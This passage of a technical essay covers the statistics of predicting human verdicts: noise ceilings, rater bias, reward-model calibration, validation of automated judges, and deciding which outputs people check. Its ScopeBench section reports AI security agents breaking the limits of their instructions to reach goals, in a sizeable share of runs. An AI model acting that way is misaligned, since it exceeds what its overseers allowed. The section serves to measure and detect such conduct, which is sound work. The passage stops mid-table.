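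These limits depend on the set of items. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose many divisive conflicts for their study of moral judgement. In 105 of the 135 conflicts, between 30% and 50% of the forum's verdicts were on the minority side, so no single guess could match more than 70% of the verdicts on any of them. An accuracy of 65% would be respectable on such conflicts, but less so on conflicts that divide people less.

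### The limit moves with what the predictor knows

The figures of 76.5% and 0.393 apply to a predictor that sees only the item. Suppose it also knows something about the reviewer. Half of the reviewers are lenient and approve 85% of contested items, while the other half are strict and approve 25%. The overall approval rate on contested items is still 55%, but the best possible scores on those items change:

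| What the predictor knows about the reviewer | Best accuracy | Lowest log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 0.688 |
| One earlier verdict on a contested item | 68.5% | 0.621 |
| Whether the reviewer is lenient or strict | 80% | 0.493 |

An earlier verdict helps the predictor because it is evidence of whether the reviewer is lenient. After one approval, the chance that the reviewer is lenient rises from 50% to 77%, and the chance of another approval rises from 55% to 71%. After one rejection, the chance of approval falls to 35%. More verdicts would bring the predictor's score closer to the one in the bottom row.

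How much it helps to know the reviewer depends on why reviewers disagree. If each reviewer would always repeat their own verdict on a contested item, a predictor with enough data on each reviewer could be right every time. If the chance of each verdict on an item were the same for every reviewer, knowing the reviewer would not help.

The usual name for the error that remains at the limit, *irreducible error*, can therefore mislead. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) notes that the term refers to error that nobody can remove with current models and information. Better measurement of the inputs or outcomes may remove some of it. For example, a reviewer's mood might be an unrecorded input, and a misclick is a badly measured outcome.

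### Too few raters

Testers rarely know the true approval rates, so they may estimate the limits on a model's score from the share of raters who gave each verdict. With few raters per item, this makes people seem to agree more than they do.

Take an item that splits people evenly, and ask three raters. They all agree 25% of the time and divide two to one the other 75%. The average majority share is

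$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75,$$

although the true share is 50%. The entropy is zero when the raters agree and 0.637 when they divide, so it averages 0.48 instead of 0.69. Chance differences between the raters always push these estimates in the same direction, because the majority is whichever side happened to get more votes.

The table shows the effect in the worked case. The right-hand column gives the accuracy of predicting each verdict from the majority of the other verdicts on the same item, with ties broken at random.

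| Verdicts per item | Average majority share | Average entropy | Accuracy from the other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 3 | 86.6% | 0.255 | 73.3% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 0.310 | 74.3% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 0.388 | 75.7% |
| True limit | 76.5% | 0.393 | 76.5% |

The true-rate predictor already has the best accuracy possible, but a tester with three verdicts per item would conclude that it could gain another ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues' data largely avoid this problem because they average about 400 verdicts per conflict.

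A simple correction for the entropy comes from the curvature of its graph. With two options, the second derivative of $H$ is $-1/(q(1-q))$ and the variance of an observed share is $q(1-q)/n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,H(\hat q) \approx H(q) - \frac{1}{2n}.$$

Adding $1/(2n)$ to the estimate works well with many raters but badly with three. With three, it raises the estimate for the evenly split item from 0.48 to 0.64, which is still too low, and the estimate for clear items from 0.04 to 0.20, about twice the true value.

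No formula can fully remove this bias when the number of verdicts is fixed. The expected value of anything calculated from $n$ verdicts is a polynomial in the approval rate, and neither the entropy nor the majority share is a polynomial. The lowest possible Brier score, $q(1-q)$, is a polynomial, and two verdicts per item are enough to estimate it without bias because it equals half the rate at which two reviewers disagree. In the worked case, reviewers disagree on 26.7% of items, so the lowest possible Brier score is about 0.134.

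Two verdicts per item also put bounds on the best accuracy. Let $c = |2q - 1|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The best accuracy on the item is $(1+c)/2$, and two reviewers agree with probability $(1+c^2)/2$. If $a$ is the average agreement rate over all items, then

$$a \;\le\; A^* \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

In the worked case, the agreement rate of 73.3% puts the best possible accuracy between 73.3% and 84.1%. This range is wide, but it rules out the 86.6% estimated from the majority share.

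A tester who can still collect data has a better way to estimate the entropy. The sampling method that van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma proposed for models also works with people. The tester takes one reviewer's verdict, asks further reviewers until one agrees, and computes the same sum from the number of further reviewers. On average, this estimate exactly equals the item's entropy. With two options, the method needs an average of three verdicts per item, the same as a fixed panel of three, but some items need many more. If the first reviewer rejects a clear item, the tester needs another 50 reviewers on average to find a second rejection.

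Fudenberg and colleagues use a method called *table lookup*. They split the data into ten parts, use nine to find the best single prediction for each item, and test those predictions on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test. Because the test verdicts aren't used to build the table, chance majorities among them don't inflate its score. With little data, the method instead underestimates the best possible score, since the table sometimes picks the wrong side, as the right-hand column above shows. The table also needs some smoothing before it can be scored by log loss, because a table built from two approvals gives rejection a probability of zero. Fudenberg and colleagues advise against table lookup when there are few observations per item, and suggest methods that borrow information from similar items instead.

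### Completeness

Once a tester has an estimate of the best possible error, a model's own error is easier to interpret. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a model's *completeness* as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that it captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{best possible error}}$$

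The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. A model that only matches the baseline's error has a completeness of 0%, and one that reaches the best possible error has 100%.

The 2019 version of their work applied this to 179 students who had valued 50 lotteries by stating the smallest sure payment they would prefer to playing each one. The baseline was each lottery's average payout.

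| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table lookup | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, has 65% of the baseline's error. Almost all of the remaining error comes from students valuing the same lottery differently, so another theory using only the payouts and probabilities could barely improve on it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest looking for information about the students instead, such as their valuations of other lotteries.

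A model can also have a lower error rate on one data set than on another when its completeness is about the same on both. Fudenberg and colleagues used two sets of games with three possible actions to test a model of players who reason only a few steps ahead. Its error rate was 49% on the first set and 44% on the second. The best possible error rates were 41% and 34%, and the model's completeness was 68% and 67%. When people tried to invent random sequences of coin flips, the best model of their mistakes was only 24% complete, which suggests that there are patterns left to find.

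With log loss as the error and the base-rate predictor as the baseline, completeness equals a model's pseudo-R-squared divided by the best achievable one. In the worked case, these are 0.261 and 0.279, so the slightly wrong predictor is 93% complete. Its pseudo-R-squared is much lower than its completeness because a pseudo-R-squared of 1 would require a loss of zero, which no predictor could reach.

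Completeness still depends on the error measure. With a coin flip as the baseline, the base-rate predictor is 100% complete on accuracy and 49% complete on log loss. Completeness also depends on the estimate of the limit. If the tester used the entropy from three raters, 0.255, the true-rate predictor would appear to be 52% complete on log loss. If the tester instead measured accuracy and took the limit from a lookup table built from three raters, the same predictor would appear to be 114% complete.

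*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several studies found economic models to be nearly complete on their data. A high completeness score can mean that a theory describes people well, but a model flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour would also score high. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, *restrictiveness*, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes. The tester generates many artificial patterns of behaviour and checks how closely the model can fit them. The better it fits them, the less restrictive it is, and the weaker the evidence its success with real people provides for the theory. Restrictiveness matters less to someone who only wants forecasts, provided that the model is tested on new verdicts.

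### Asking the same people twice

Another way to look for a limit is to ask people the same question again. Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, gave 58 people 60 choices between a gamble and a safe amount. Each person faced 30 of the problems a second time, at least a week later. The shares of people who took the gamble in each problem on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.85 and a mean squared difference of 0.0116. The median kappa between a person's first and second answers was 0.32.

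Some published models had correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 with people's choice rates, though on other data sets. Sifar and Srivastava conclude that these models match people's choices more closely than people match their own choices on a retest, and that fits beyond the retest level are probably due to overfitting.

The retest is a noisier benchmark than this argument allows, because only about 29 people answered each problem twice. If chance agreement is about 50%, a kappa of 0.32 means that people switched on about 34% of repeated choices. Suppose that they switched independently of one another and that the underlying choice rates never changed. The expected mean squared difference between the two sessions would be

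$$\frac{0.34}{29} \approx 0.0117,$$

which is almost exactly what Sifar and Srivastava found. There is no sign here that the group's preferences shifted between sessions.

A good model should also correlate more strongly with the choice rates from either session than the two sessions correlate with each other. Both sessions' rates contain sampling noise, while the predictions of a model that predicted the stable rates exactly would contain none. If the sessions correlate at 0.85, such a model's expected correlation with either one is $\sqrt{0.85} \approx 0.92$. In a larger group, the noise would be smaller and both correlations would be higher. The published correlations of up to 0.95 could therefore be real, but they could also reflect overfitting.

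Sifar and Srivastava report more direct evidence of overfitting. A regression model that had won an earlier prediction contest had a mean squared error of 0.004 when they fitted and tested it on people's first answers to all 60 problems. When they fitted it on one session and tested it on the other, the error was 0.011. But the first test used choice rates from all 58 people, and the second used rates from about 29. Sampling noise alone would produce errors of about 0.004 and 0.0075, so the smaller group accounts for roughly half of the increase, and overfitting may explain the rest.

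Their warning does hold for extreme fits. They show that if two sessions correlate at 0.85, a model that correlates at 0.98 with one can't exceed 0.94 with the other. A model that fits such a small group so closely has almost certainly learned some of the group's chance variation.

In the contest data, people's earlier answers predicted their individual choices better than the models did. Kappa was 0.32 between people's earlier and later answers, compared with 0.22 for a standard model and 0.23 for the winner. This makes sense because a person's earlier answer carries information about that person that the models lacked. A model's accuracy can still exceed the rate at which people agree with themselves. By the inequality above, an agreement rate of 66% allows a best accuracy of up to 78%. For example, someone who takes a gamble 78% of the time will match their own previous answer only about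 66% of the time, but a predictor that always expects them to gamble will be right 78% of the time.

Some apparent inconsistency also arises because people have different information on the two occasions. In a second experiment, 47 people learned about each gamble by sampling its outcomes before choosing. Their kappa was 0.33 overall. On problems where their samples showed nearly the same difference in average payoff both times, kappa was between 0.73 and 0.78.

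The delay between the two questions probably matters as well. When Chen and colleagues asked their control group to judge a conflict again in the same session, people changed their verdict or lost confidence only 5.3% of the time. Moral conflicts may differ from gambles in other ways, but people who answered minutes earlier can remember what they said. An immediate retest may therefore make people look more predictable than they would be a week later.

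### Centaur and the noise ceiling

Researchers often call an estimate of the best possible score a *noise ceiling*. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced the model of the same name, estimates one for two of the experiments in its data. In one, people chose between gambles, and in the other, between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Most of the other experiments involved learning or reacting to earlier events, which makes a ceiling hard to estimate.

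Centaur's score was well above the ceiling in both experiments. This is possible because the estimate of the ceiling treated each response separately, while Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has repeatedly waited for the larger payment will probably wait again. In some experiments with gambles, participants also face the same choice several times in one sitting, as Sifar and Srivastava note, and a model given the earlier answers can predict a repeat.

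Binz and colleagues then had Centaur predict each response independently, without the person's earlier choices. Its performance fell to about half of the estimated ceiling, roughly level with the cognitive models designed for those tasks. When Centaur had access to earlier choices, its log loss was 0.43 in both experiments, compared with 0.66 for the cognitive models. Most of its advantage on these two tasks therefore seems to come from access to those choices, rather than from better predictions of how people respond to a new problem.

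The independent test may understate Centaur's ability, since the model was trained on transcripts of whole sessions and isolated questions are unusual for it. Still, its result is more relevant for predicting the verdict of a reviewer with no recorded history. If the reviewer's past verdicts are available, the higher score is the relevant one, and the tester needs a ceiling that takes those verdicts into account.

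## Testing reward models and automated judges

A reward model usually sees a prompt and some responses, but no information about the person who will compare them. Disagreement between people therefore limits its score, as it limited Centaur's when Centaur had no access to a participant's earlier choices. Developers mostly report accuracy for reward models and agreement rates for automated judges. Neither figure shows whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

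### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance $P$ that a person prefers response A to response B is $1/(1 + e^{-g})$, the logistic function of the gap $g = r_A - r_B$ between their rewards. Developers fit the rewards by minimising log loss. For a comparison that A won, the slope of the loss in $g$ is $-(1 - P)$, so a comparison pushes the gap hardest when the model gave the person's choice a low probability. If a share $q$ of people prefer A, the pushes in the two directions balance when $P = q$, which gives

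$$g = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For a 70% preference for A, the gap between the two responses' rewards is 0.85. If everyone in the training data preferred A, no finite gap is large enough to match the data exactly, so longer training keeps widening the gap.

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine only the differences between those responses' rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for that prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities. A reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't mean people would be more likely to approve the first response. To predict approval, a developer also needs judgments of individual responses.

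The model also assumes that reward gaps add, so odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at six to one. This can fail when annotators differ. Suppose half of them follow the Bradley-Terry model, preferring A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, and so A to C 98.8% of the time. The other half choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single set of rewards that fits both figures predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. More data would not remove the error, because no single set of rewards fits all three pairs.

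### Accuracy and the scale of rewards

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher reward to the response the person preferred. It depends on the sign of the gap between the two rewards, not its size. Multiplying every reward by five turns a gap of 0.85 into 4.25 and a predicted probability of 70% into 98.6%, but accuracy stays the same.

Multiplying a reward model's score gaps by a positive constant can change its log loss a great deal without changing its accuracy. Suppose that people prefer one response 70% of the time in every pair, and the reward model always scores that response higher. If the gap between the two scores is always 0.85, the log loss is 0.611, the lowest possible. If the gap is always 4.25, the log loss is 1.289, far worse than the 0.693 from assigning each response a 50% chance. Accuracy is 70% in both cases. Temperature scaling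 with $T = 5$ would reduce the larger gaps to 0.85 and the log loss to 0.611.

Whether the scale matters in practice depends on what developers do with the rewards. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, so multiplying all rewards by five changes nothing. Reinforcement learning is different. The usual training objective rewards high-scoring responses but penalises the system for moving away from its starting behaviour, and a constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The system that maximises this objective has the odds

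$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training. Multiplying the rewards by five is the same as dividing $\beta$ by five. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by 2.3, and a gap of 4.25 multiplies them by 70. A developer can compensate by changing $\beta$ or rescaling the rewards, but only after noticing that the scale is off.

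### Benchmark accuracy and training results

A reward model's accuracy is useful to a developer mainly if it predicts how good the resulting AI system will be. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The labels mostly record whether a response is correct, safe or on topic, and come from programs, language models and manual checks. Malik and colleagues chose such labels partly because human preferences are subjective. The benchmark is therefore closer to a test of predicting the truth than of predicting human verdicts.

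One part of it tests more than the top guess, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Multiplying all rewards by five doesn't change this comparison either, so the test can't detect a reward model whose probabilities are all too extreme.

Benchmark scores predicted results well for best-of-N sampling. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests, their average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The responses came from a fairly weak language model. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger language models, but those gave too many correct responses to show differences between the reward models. The correlation could well be lower for the systems that developers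 now train.

The researchers then trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The language model averaged 54.1 before this training. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Its two right-hand columns average different sets of tests.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
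|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer, built on a different base model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Best scorer from the same model family | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Mediocre scorer from the same family | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Poor scorer, trained on reversed preferences | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Worst scorer, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

A very inaccurate reward model harmed the system, but above a modest level of accuracy, benchmark scores barely predicted the results of PPO training. Nine reward models came from the same family as the trained system and saw similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but PPO training with them gave results between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation within this group is about −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with nine models. The most accurate reward model in the whole set barely improved the system. Malik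 and colleagues attribute such failures to using a reward model that came from a different base model than the system being trained, or that learned from different prompts.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports the same contrast with another language model. Accuracy was generally more strongly related to results under best-of-N sampling than under PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could also produce systems of quite different quality.

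*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. It proves that training is slow when the rewards for the responses a system currently produces have low variance, however accurately the reward model ranks them. A small case shows why. Suppose a system produces response A with probability $\pi$ and otherwise B. As training raises the log-odds of A, the expected reward rises at the rate

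$$\pi(1-\pi)(r_A - r_B).$$

If both responses are equally likely, this rate is 0.21 for a gap of 0.85 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. A reward model with either gap ranks the pair correctly. Rescaling the rewards could fix this example, but it would not help when a reward model separates only responses the system never writes and gives nearly equal rewards to the ones it does write. Training with the same reward model can therefore be fast for one system and slow for another, which may explain part of what Malik and colleagues found when the base models differed.

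Calibration doesn't guarantee fast training. When people are evenly split between two responses, a calibrated reward model gives them equal rewards, and the model being trained on those rewards learns nothing from that pair. That seems right if the aim is to follow people's preferences.

The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether measures of reward models predict how much people like the language models trained with them. Nine reward models scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous responses. They used 12,190 votes to estimate how much people liked each copy. Of the measures they tried on human preference data, pairwise accuracy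 best predicted these ratings. A reward model's lowest accuracy in any category of prompt was a better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits its weakest area.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluation and the ratings. This is based on only nine reward models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of several measures on the same data also inflates the correlation.

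Their result also can't show that accuracy is more useful than log loss. They included a Brier score among their measures, but it assessed predictions of which language model was better overall, not which response a person preferred in a single comparison. Their training method used only the order of the rewards. For each prompt, it took the highest-scoring response as the good example and a random lower-scoring one as the bad example, so multiplying every reward by five would have produced the same training data. So far, accuracy has predicted results best where developers used only the order of the rewards, as in this experiment and in best-of-N sampling. None of these experiments varied only the scale of the rewards, so how much scale contributes to the weaker results under PPO remains unknown.

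The accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing the maximum possible accuracy. On Frick and colleagues' human preference data, with ties excluded, one of the best reward models matched 66.6% of votes and a combination of several automated judges matched 68.6%. Each comparison had one vote, but a second vote on even a sample of the comparisons would give bounds on that maximum.

### Calibration when annotators disagree

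Testing a reward model's calibration is no harder than testing any other predictor's, but many preference data sets list the preferred response first, which can distort the result. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reward model gives one response in every pair a 70% chance of being preferred. It gives the first-listed response 70% in 70% of pairs and 30% in the rest. Since the first-listed response is always the preferred one, the observed frequency is 100% in both groups, and the expected calibration error comes out at 0.42 instead of zero.

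*RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by adding a flipped copy of every comparison, with the order of the responses and the outcome reversed. In the example, predictions of 70% then come true 70% of the time, and predictions of 30% come true 30% of the time. The copies contain no new information, so a tester must still count each pair once when calculating a margin of error. Flipping also makes the base rate exactly 50%, so a coin flip is the right reference for a pseudo-R-squared on preference data. It usually isn't the right reference for approve-or-reject verdicts.

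Some reward models return a range for the preference probability instead of one number. *RewardUQ* extends calibration error to these ranges by penalising lower limits that are too high and upper limits that are too low. A range from 0 to 100% is never penalised, so testers should also report the width of the ranges. Ordinary calibration error has the same weakness, because the base-rate predictor can get a perfect score.

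How a data set combines annotators' votes also affects the scale of a reward model's scores. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a majority vote of three annotators favours A 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five does so 84% of the time. A reward model trained on single votes should learn a gap of 0.85 between the scores of A and B, while one trained on the majority of five should learn a gap of 1.64. Both are well calibrated for the labels they learned from, but only the first gives the probability that one person will choose A.

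Ties cause another mismatch because the usual Bradley-Terry model has no neutral option, so its probability refers only to people who have a preference. If 43.9% of annotators are neutral, as on harmlessness in the *PERSONAJUDGE* data, and the rest favour A by 70% to 30%, only 39% of all annotators prefer A.

Tao and colleagues studied recalibration under disagreement in classifiers, not reward models. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) also studied classifiers, testing predictions of how five annotators would rate the severity of bullying in online comments. Recalibration with 12 parameters brought the predicted distributions to a distance of 0.233 from the annotators' on one measure. Also training the model on the annotators' distributions lowered the distance only to 0.228. Reward models could plausibly behave similarly, in which case developers could keep their existing model and spend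 their annotation budget on several votes per comparison for recalibration. But a reward model gives only one number per response, so recalibration has less information to use than it does with a classifier, which gives a separate score for each label.

### What agreement rates leave out

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by its percentage agreement with people or by kappa, and both share the faults of accuracy. Some validations are weaker. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares humans with two language models as judges of 242 customer-service conversations, mainly by dividing the average human score by the average judge score. On some measures of safety in telecom conversations, the human average was three to six times as high, which shows a problem. But a ratio near one, such as the one reported for efficiency, is weak evidence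 of agreement. In the worked case, a judge that approved the same share of items as the reviewers, 76.5%, but chose them at random would have a ratio of exactly one and agree with the reviewers only 64% of the time.

Rank correlations measure only how consistently two sets of scores order the same items, so they miss errors that leave the order unchanged. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled a different jury of language models for each text. For each of ten judges, a separate model estimated the probability that the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. Li and colleagues formed the jury from the judges with the highest probabilities and weighted their scores by those probabilities. They chose the size of the jury by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, which would be the same if the jury scored every text one point too high. Halving all the estimated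 probabilities would change neither the jury nor its scores, so a high tau doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. Their calibration matters if someone later uses them to decide which texts a person should read.

A judge can be trained to give good probabilities. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tuned language models to match the distribution of people's preferences and scored them on calibration error, Brier score and agreement. The method improved all three. One Qwen model reached 85.75% agreement and had the best calibration of the methods compared. With reinforcement learning, a reward based on the Brier score consistently beat one based on log loss, probably because the heavy log penalties for near-zero probabilities made training unstable. This is a reason to prefer the Brier score for training in such a set-up, but not for testing the finished judge.

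*Judging with Confidence* also measured *position bias*, a judge's tendency to change its answer depending on which response comes first. With two methods that only recalibrate a judge's probabilities, its verdicts were consistent in about 65% to 80% of cases. A reward model that scores each response separately can't have position bias. If a judge sees both responses at once, a tester should ask in both orders and check that the two probabilities for the same response agree. Averaging over the orders can make a judge look calibrated even when its probabilities are miscalibrated in each order.

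### Checking a judge where people disagree

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) validates its automated judge more carefully. It tests whether AI agents that look for security flaws stay within the limits of their instructions. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent can reach the goal only by breaking those limits. A program catches agents that submit the forbidden result. The judge, based on Claude Sonnet 5, reads the records of the other runs and decides whether any action broke the limits.

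Caldwell and colleagues first compared the judge with five annotators on 100 runs. The annotators marked each action they considered a violation, and the majority decided the label for the run. All five agreed on 68 runs, and the judge matched 67 of those. The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| Annotators' verdict | Runs | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, violation | 57 | 57 |
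| Unanimous, no violation | 11 | 10 |
| Split, majority for violation | 17 | 17 |
| Split, majority against | 15 | 7 |

The judge's overall accuracy was 91%, compared with 74% for calling every run a violation. Its accuracy was 99% on unanimous runs and 75% on contested ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on the share of contested runs in the sample.

Caldwell and colleagues point out that the judge differed from the majority mainly where the experts were undecided, which is a fair defence of individual verdicts. If 40% of annotators would call a run a violation, a fresh panel of five would reach a majority for "violation" 32% of the time, so some of the judge's apparent errors could be due to who happened to be on the panel. But in all eight disagreements on split runs, the judge flagged a violation and the majority did not. The judge flagged 25 of the 32 split runs, while the majority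 flagged 17. Random differences between panels would produce errors both ways, so the judge is probably stricter than the typical annotator. That may be acceptable when a missed violation is worse than a false alarm.

The researchers had access to these 100 runs while developing the judge, so they carried out a second audit on new runs. One expert labelled 100 runs that the program had not flagged, half of which the judge had flagged. The expert did not know which AI model had produced each run or whether the judge had flagged it. The expert found violations in 36 of the 50 runs flagged by the judge and in none of the other 50.

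Because the sample contained far more flagged runs than the full data, these counts need reweighting. The judge flagged 331 of the 1,213 runs in question, or about 27%. The share of acceptable runs that it correctly cleared is therefore

$$\frac{0.73}{0.73 + 0.27 \times \tfrac{14}{50}} \approx 0.905,$$

compared with 78% in the raw sample. Finding no missed violations in 50 cleared runs is also less conclusive than the reported 100% detection rate suggests. It is compatible with violations in up to about 6% of cleared runs, which would put the detection rate at about 82%.

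Caldwell and colleagues used the audit to correct their main results. If a judge flags a share $f$ of runs, detects a share $s$ of real violations and correctly clears a share $c$ of acceptable runs, the estimated true violation rate is

$$\frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.8, the correction raised the share of runs within bounds from 70.0% to 77.4%. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every AI model it assesses. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may depend on the model, and 100 audited runs spread over eight models are too few to check this.

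The audit also had only one expert, so it can't show which of the 14 false alarms other experts would have called violations. A judge that gave a probability for each run would allow a better test. The first sample already has five annotators' votes on each run, and the judge's probabilities could be compared with each vote using a Brier score. Where two annotators in five would object, the judge would then score best on average by stating 40%.

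### Simulating one person's verdicts

*PERSONAJUDGE* sets a harder task: predicting a particular annotator's judgements. Each language model received up to eight of that person's earlier judgements, sometimes with spoken explanations or a log of what the person had clicked and read. It then predicted whether the person would prefer A, prefer B or stay neutral on new comparisons.

Averaged over all set-ups, the simulated annotators were right 48.0% of the time on harmlessness and 51.0% on helpfulness, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The same models without information about the person scored 45.2% and 49.6%. Explanations helped most, and the click logs often made predictions worse. The researchers' recommended set-up, with eight examples and explanations, reached 58.1% and 55.8%.

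Some of this gain came from using the annotator's own examples. When the researchers substituted another annotator's examples, accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the simulations did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's own most frequent answer. They were 1.9 points less accurate than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and with 21 annotators per task, either difference could easily be due to chance.

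The design may have put the simulations at a disadvantage. When choosing examples, He and colleagues balanced neutral answers against preferences as far as possible, regardless of how often the person was actually neutral. Someone who was neutral 70% of the time and someone who was neutral 20% of the time would both appear neutral in about half of their examples. The simple rule uses these overall frequencies, which the balancing removes from the examples. Combining a simulation with each person's overall frequencies might predict better than either alone, and log loss would be a good way to test this.

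He and colleagues also looked at cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority of people who judged the item. The simulations gave the annotator's exact answer in 36.7% of these cases on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. The researchers stress that a predictor of the majority would score zero, which follows from how the cases were selected. Random guessing among three answers would score 33.3%, so the simulations did only slightly better than chance. Further analysis in the paper does find that when the simulations' answers differ from the majority's, they tend to follow the individual's.

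Average accuracy also hides whose verdicts a simulation gets wrong. On helpfulness, accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 38.6% to 65.5%. People who often stayed neutral or disagreed with others were harder to predict. The share of neutral answers was fairly stable across tasks for the ten people who did both (correlation 0.73), so staying neutral is probably a personal habit and not just a response to the items. If developers replaced annotators with the simulations that had the best average accuracy, those simulations would misrepresent these people most. Reporting scores for each annotator would reveal the problem.

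### Quick and considered verdicts

All these tests use the verdicts people gave in the time available. Reviewers might decide differently with more time, and oversight may depend more on what they would decide after checking properly. Carefully checked verdicts are expensive to collect. Singh and colleagues' annotators needed roughly 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, and Caldwell and colleagues used a single expert for their second audit because reading long records is costly.

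The predictor that best forecasts quick verdicts may not be the best at forecasting considered ones. In the worked case, suppose that reviewers given an hour instead of a few minutes would find more faults in contested items and approve only 30% of them, but would reach the same verdicts on clear items. The true-rate predictor still gives contested items 0.55, and its overall log loss on the considered verdicts is 0.418. The slightly wrong predictor, which gives them 0.45, now does better, with a loss of 0.378. The lowest possible loss for a predictor that only separates clear items from contested ones is 0.354.

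A small set of considered verdicts would be enough to recalibrate either predictor to 0.30 on contested items, but this would not suffice if extra time changed opinions on only some of them. Suppose half of the contested items have a hidden fault, and approval of those falls to 5% while approval of the others stays at 55%. The average is still 30%, but a predictor that could recognise the faulty items would have a log loss of 0.443 on these contested items, compared with 0.611 for one that gave them all 0.30. To close that gap, the predictor needs information about which items reviewers would change their minds on, and quick verdicts may not contain it.

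## Using predicted verdicts to decide what people check

Whether a predictor forecasts quick verdicts or considered ones, a team that can't check every output can use the forecasts to choose which outputs people look at. Suppose a human check costs 1, and passing an output that the reviewer would have rejected costs 20. If a check takes half an hour, a missed rejection is then as bad as ten hours of extra checking. When the probability of rejection is $r$, passing the output unchecked costs $20r$ on average, so a check is worthwhile if $r$ is above 5%. More generally, if a check costs $C$ and a missed rejection costs $L$, the cutoff is

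$$c = \frac{C}{L}.$$

This calculation assumes that a check always reveals the reviewer's verdict and prevents the loss. It also leaves out any bug that reviewers would miss, even one that would cause a large loss.

In the worked case, passing a clear item costs 0.4 on average and passing a contested one costs 9. With the true-rate predictor, the team passes clear items and checks contested ones, at a mean cost of 0.7 per item. The slightly wrong predictor leads to the same decisions, because its predicted rejection rate for contested items (55%) and the true rate (45%) are both above the 5% threshold for checking. The base-rate predictor gives every item a 23.5% chance of rejection, so the team checks everything, at a mean cost of 1.0. The overconfident predictor gives every item a 1% chance, so the team checks nothing, and the mean cost is 4.7. Recalibration would turn the overconfident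 predictor into the base-rate predictor and save 3.7 per item. Saving a further 0.3 requires a predictor that separates clear items from contested ones.

Accuracy is a bad guide here. The overconfident predictor is more accurate than the slightly wrong one, but using it costs nearly seven times as much. Log loss puts these predictors in the right order, but it can mislead too. An *overcautious* predictor that gives approval a probability of 0.94 on clear items and 0.55 on contested ones has the same log loss as the slightly wrong predictor to three decimal places (0.403), and better accuracy and Brier score. But its 6% chance of rejection on clear items is just above the cutoff, so the team checks everything.

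The table shows the mean cost per item when a check costs 1 and a missed rejection costs 2, 10, 20 or 200.

| Predictor | 2 (cutoff 50%) | 10 (cutoff 10%) | 20 (cutoff 5%) | 200 (cutoff 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
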